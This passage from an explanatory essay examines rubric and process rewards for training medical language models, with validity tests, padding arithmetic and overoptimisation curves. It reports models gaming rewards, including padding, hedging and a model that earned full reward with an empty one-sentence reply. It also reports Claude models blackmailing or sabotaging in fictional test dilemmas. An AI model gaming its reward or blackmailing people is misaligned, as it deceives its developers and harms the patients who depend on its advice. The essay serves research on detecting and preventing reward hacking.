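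Errors by the judge make the problem worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge or a strong one, then had three leading language models check the credit each judge gave. Early in medical training with the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria. By the end, all three rejected 65%. A typical mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

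But even the strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain. Other language models preferred the trained model's responses for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models can also gain points with stock disclaimers, but they did not isolate the effect of hedging.

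### When rubrics help, and how to repair them

Rubric training is not always harmful. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked and then got worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training improved writing, and judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing did not have the same problem.

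They also tried to repair the medical reward by grouping the criteria, as in the last row of the fever example. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, and its ordinary HealthBench score was 35.0. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist did almost exactly as well, so strict grouping may not be essential.

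All these versions remained well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can gain by writing more. If the long response to the parent had included the right dose of fever medicine, it would have completed the home-care group and scored 57%, still ahead of the short one.

Training a model to imitate the good responses supplied with RubricHub, without any reward, worked better on the physicians' criteria, raising the score to 66.3. It also matched ProRubric on ordinary HealthBench questions, but it lowered accuracy on MedQA from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left MedQA accuracy almost unchanged.

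Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, make unnecessary content cost something. Their method, FORK, splits a response into sentences and calculates precision, the share that are both necessary and correct. It combines this with recall, the share of rubric points earned:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. In the fever example, suppose all five sentences of the short response are necessary and correct, but only ten of the long response's forty are. With β = 1, the short response scores 60% and the long one 37%.

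| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Usual rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with general criteria for necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

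Adding two general criteria to the rubric, one against padding and one against false claims, barely helped, because the model could still get more reward from the other criteria. Weighting the existing criteria about what to avoid more heavily didn't help much either. FORK kept most of the gain in recall while making the responses much shorter.

FORK can penalize useful information because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it counts as padding and can lower the reward. The usual rubric would ignore the warning.

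The size of these improvements also depends on the judge. When Ryu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions, the win rate of a simpler version of FORK rose from 44.0% to 84.6%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one language model judge chose the untrained medical model in 66% of comparisons and another chose it in 94%. Researchers have tested both rubric repairs directly for gaming, but not across separate panels of clinicians, and no evidence shows that patients would do better with the resulting advice.

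## Testing a process reward before training on it

Developers can test a process reward before training on it, much as examiners try out an examination before using it to fail candidates. The measurement specialist Michael Kane's validity argument is a good plan for this. It divides the path from a performance to a decision into separate inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

### From step scores to a decision to train

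Suppose a developer wants to train a model to diagnose emergency patients. The model reads a record, writes its reasoning in steps and gives a diagnosis. Twelve doctors at one hospital have labelled several thousand steps as sound or unsound, and a second model, trained on those labels, scores each new step from 0 to 1. The reward is the average of the step scores. A developer who trains on this reward relies on four inferences.

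| Inference | What the developer assumes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A step's score reflects whether the step is sound | Doctors who did not supply the labels agree with the scores, and wording and length make little difference |
| Generalisation | Other cases and other doctors would give about the same result | Scores hold steady on new cases and with a second panel |
| Extrapolation | Attempts that score well show reasoning that would work on real patients | Better diagnosticians score higher, and scores track what happened to patients |
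| Implications | Training on the reward will improve the model's diagnoses | The trained model does better on a measure that played no part in its training |

The argument for training on a process reward fails if any one inference in it is wrong. For example, if the scorer gives high marks to any step that mentions a blood test, adding a hundred cases only measures that bias more precisely.

A reward differs most from an examination in the last inference, because training on a reward changes the model, whereas passing a student doesn't change the student. Evidence collected before training therefore can't settle this inference. *The interpretation-use argument* notes that Kane meant the four inferences as examples, not a checklist, so a developer who only wants to pick the best of several finished answers can drop the claim about training.

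McNamara and colleagues applied Kane's framework to their cerebral palsy examination. For each of the framework's four inferences, they listed what would count against it, such as low reliability, and they set some thresholds in advance, including an internal consistency above 0.65. After the pilot, they accepted the scoring inference and only partly accepted the other three. Developers have even more reason to set thresholds in advance, because they will want the reward to pass after paying twelve doctors for labels.

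A project can continue after a mixed result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks, and the last step is to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports the reward only for patients with chest pain, the developer can limit its use to those patients.

### The tests

| Test | Procedure | Failing result |
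|---|---|---|
| Content-free answers | Submit the same text for every patient, such as a stock paragraph about weighing the evidence | A fixed text scores as well as the untrained model's average attempt |
| Padding | Add true but useless steps to existing attempts | A padded wrong attempt overtakes an unpadded right one |
| Experts and novices | Have experienced doctors and students write out their reasoning on the same cases | Students score as high as doctors who diagnose better |
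| Second panel | Have doctors elsewhere label the same steps, and train a second scorer on their labels | The two scorers rank attempts differently much more often than scorers trained on two halves of the first panel |
| New cases | Score several models on cases from other hospitals and specialties | The order of the models depends on which cases came up |
| Changed finding | Alter the finding that decides the diagnosis, and leave the written reasoning as it was | The score barely moves |
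| Crossed reasons and answers | Write some attempts that reach the right diagnosis by bad reasoning and some that reach the wrong one by good reasoning | The attempts with the right diagnosis score higher |

The first test takes the least work, and the midpoint strategy on script concordance tests shows why it is worth running. Comparing experts with novices is probably the weakest test, because a reward for using medical abbreviations would also separate doctors from students, and a sound reward might give doctors lower scores for leaving out obvious steps, as checklists did. The last test would probably catch scorers trained on labels that partly measure the outcome.

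### A padded attempt

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the arithmetic of padding for a reward that averages step scores. If an attempt has *k* steps that average *r*, and someone adds *m* useless steps that average *s*, the score changes by

*m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) × (*s* − *r*)

Suppose one attempt reaches the wrong diagnosis in five steps averaging 0.70, and another reaches the right one in five steps averaging 0.82. A sentence that merely repeats part of the record scores 0.90, because it is true. Adding ten such sentences to the wrong attempt raises its average from 0.70 to 0.83, which is higher than the right attempt's score. With more padding, its score approaches 0.90, so padding raises the score of any attempt whose own steps average less than that. The developer can detect this risk before training by measuring only the average score of a useless sentence.

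Shihab and colleagues tried this on 4,687 mathematics solutions with five PRMs. Padding raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with a PRM from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but for only 1.9% with one called RLHFlow. The threshold is relative, so some of these increases may be trivial, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

RLHFlow's PRM looks robust to padding, but its scores barely correlated with whether the answer was right (0.10). A reward that gave every solution the same score would be unaffected by padding too, so a developer also needs tests in which the score should change.

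Two other PRMs were more sensitive to the order of the steps than to padding, so results for one PRM are a poor guide to another. Screening for suspiciously high scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because their scores stayed within the normal range.

### A changed finding

A reward can resist padding and still depend little on the patient's findings. Suppose a breathless patient's record shows raised neck veins and a high BNP, which point to heart failure. The developer scores two written attempts, one arguing for heart failure and the other for pneumonia. The developer then edits the record so that the neck veins and BNP are normal and the X-ray shows pneumonia, and scores the same two attempts again.

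| | Attempt arguing for heart failure | Attempt arguing for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First reward, original record | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| First reward, edited record | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Second reward, original record | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second reward, edited record | 0.86 | 0.43 |

On the original record, the two rewards look equally good. After the edit, the second still scores the heart failure attempt higher, so it must depend mostly on something other than the findings, perhaps the quality of the writing. The developer can repeat this test with 50 edited records and count how often the higher score switches to the other attempt, which would never happen if the reward did not depend on the record.

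Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a very similar test in mathematics. When they changed the numbers in a question but kept the old solution, scores fell by an average of 0.85 with Qwen's PRM and 0.45 with the Skywork PRM, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they deleted the question, scores fell by only 0.07 and 0.20. The small drop is partly reasonable, because a reader can often work out the question from the solution, but it still suggests that the PRMs mostly check whether the steps are consistent with one another. A medical reward with that weakness would score a coherent argument highly even if it was about the wrong patient.

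Changing the evidence while keeping the written reasoning fixed tests whether the reward follows the evidence. A developer also needs to test the model, because a reward can follow the evidence perfectly even when the model's written reasons had no influence on its answer. For this, Jiang and colleagues recommend a faithfulness experiment in which the model responds afresh to the changed evidence.

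### Scores and real patients

Extrapolation is harder to check, because someone has to compare scores with results on real patients. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that every medical benchmark should be tested this way, and they did this for MedQA, the set of licensing-style questions. They matched each question to ten hospital records in which the doctor had settled on the drug or diagnosis the question asks about. Then they tested seven models on both the questions and the records. The table shows three of the models. Its last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from the other three columns.

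| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on matched patients | Matched patients, if the model got the question right | Matched patients, if it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Across the seven models, the correlation between the two accuracies was about −0.06, so MedQA scores did not predict which model would do better on the patients. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so its 28% accuracy may partly reflect a tendency not to answer.

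Alaa and colleagues also conclude that answering a question correctly hardly predicts success with the matching patients. They compare the fourth column with the third, which makes the questions look less informative than they are. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and shows almost no difference for GPT-4 but a large one for PMY MedLlama. MedQA apparently ranks models badly but still shows, for some models, which topics they know. Training instead needs a score that ranks one model's attempts at the same case, and a developer would have to test directly whether a score does this.

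Because hospitals are often reluctant to share patient records, Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run the comparisons themselves and publish only the results. This approach would work for rewards as well as benchmarks. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge other views, including that researchers should measure how a model affects doctors' decisions instead of refining benchmarks.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which cites Alaa and colleagues, Kearns (2026) tries to estimate models' underlying abilities from many benchmarks at once. Kearns found that the abilities that earlier methods extracted often measured little more than model size. This is a problem for developers who might substitute a large model and a small one for experts and novices. The large model will do better on almost any test, so its higher score is weak evidence that the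 test measures reasoning.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that benchmarks mislead mainly because of unstated assumptions about how people will use a model, and that better benchmarks can't fix all of these. Their example is a trial in which models identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors, while members of the public who consulted the models identified 34%. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own lowered the models' accuracy to 83%, and spreading the exchange over several turns lowered it to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30-point drop to what people did with the advice, which only a study of people can reveal.

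The two positions are compatible. A developer could have found about half of that gap by testing with patients' own words in multi-turn conversations, the kind of realism Alaa and colleagues ask for. Some newer benchmark papers already make weaker claims about their scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines the ability it aims to measure and does not treat a high score as readiness for clinical use.

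### Why one pass is not enough

Passing every test shows only that a reward works on the attempts the developer thought to try. Few examination candidates search systematically for flaws in the scoring, but training amounts to such a search and can find flaws the developer doesn't know about.

The rewording test in *Reward Under Attack* gave different results before and after training. Before training, rewording solutions without changing the mathematics lowered Skywork's scores by an average of only 0.02. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small model on scores from a smaller Skywork PRM. On new problems, the trained model's average reward was 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the untrained model. Rewording the trained model's solutions cut the reward to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%.

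When trained with Qwen's PRM, the model learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward reached the maximum within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero. Giving the PRM that sentence as a content-free answer before training would have exposed the flaw. The problems were hard for such a small model, so even a good reward might not have raised accuracy much, but it would not have given full marks to an empty reply.

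Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a model's responses changes as a developer optimises them harder against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised responses against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

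They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which increases as the model's responses become less like the original model's. When the smaller reward model picks the best of *n* attempts, the gain in gold score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among more attempts has these effects:

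| Attempts to choose from | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In the experiments, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that point, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

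Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that adding labels raises the largest achievable gain only slowly. This maximum grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. If one in a hundred possible responses is relevant to a given question, their formula implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum by only about 20%. A developer with few labels should therefore stop training earlier.

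Both studies used reward models that score whole responses, so a process reward might peak sooner or later than these curves suggest. The developer has to find the peak by repeating the tests on the model's current attempts during training and by tracking a measure kept out of training. For the diagnostic model, this measure could be its accuracy on patients from another hospital whose diagnoses were later confirmed. If the developer also uses the measure to choose between versions of the model, it gradually becomes a target too. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such reuse doesn't always invalidate an estimate but may require a much larger sample.

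A developer might also add the failed tests to the training data, but this can make the tests less useful as warnings without fixing the broader problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. One test put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone or sabotage work to reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

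Training on three million tokens of advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on advice also did better on the audits. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples instead of rewarding them, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with rewards. These results suggest that training the diagnostic model on padded attempts marked as bad may teach it to avoid only that form of padding. The developer would need to test it on new kinds of padding to find out.

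### The case for rewarding only the answer

Because this testing is expensive, a developer could reasonably reward only correct diagnoses and have doctors audit the reasoning occasionally. The developer can check diagnoses against confirmed records without a learned judge, which fluent writing can mislead. The audits also stay informative, because the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that looks good to the auditors. A bad process reward could be worse than none, since it might teach the model to write the kind of polished argument that an auditor would pass.

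But occasional audits easily miss rare faults. If 1% of attempts contain a dangerous fault, 200 randomly chosen audits have an 87% chance of including at least one such attempt (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 audits. Finding a fault also doesn't correct it. If the developer retrains the model after each audit until the auditors stop reporting faults, the audit becomes a slow and expensive process reward, with the same risk of improving only what the auditors check.

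Rewarding only the answer is better when answers are easy to check and bad reasoning soon leads to wrong ones, as it usually does in mathematics. It is also better when people rely on the model's written reasoning to catch its mistakes, since training on how that reasoning looks can make it less informative. In diagnosis, however, bad reasoning often does not lead to a wrong answer. Most of the faulty reasoning in the Dutch records came with no diagnostic error, so a reward for the diagnosis alone would have reinforced it.

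A process reward also has the stronger case there, as it does for treatment plans with no single right answer and for problems so hard that the model almost never succeeds. Even in these cases, the developer has to show that the reward still works after as much training as they intend to do. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process and outcome checks. With both, the model that learned to reply with one empty sentence would at least have earned no outcome reward.

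A process score that isn't good enough to train on can still help auditors choose which attempts to check. Suppose 0.1% of attempts contain a dangerous fault, and the scorer flags 1% of all attempts, including half of the faulty ones. Then one in 20 flagged attempts is faulty. Auditing 200 flagged attempts would find about ten faults, while auditing 200 random attempts would probably find none. Because the model isn't trained on the score, training doesn't reward it for avoiding flags.
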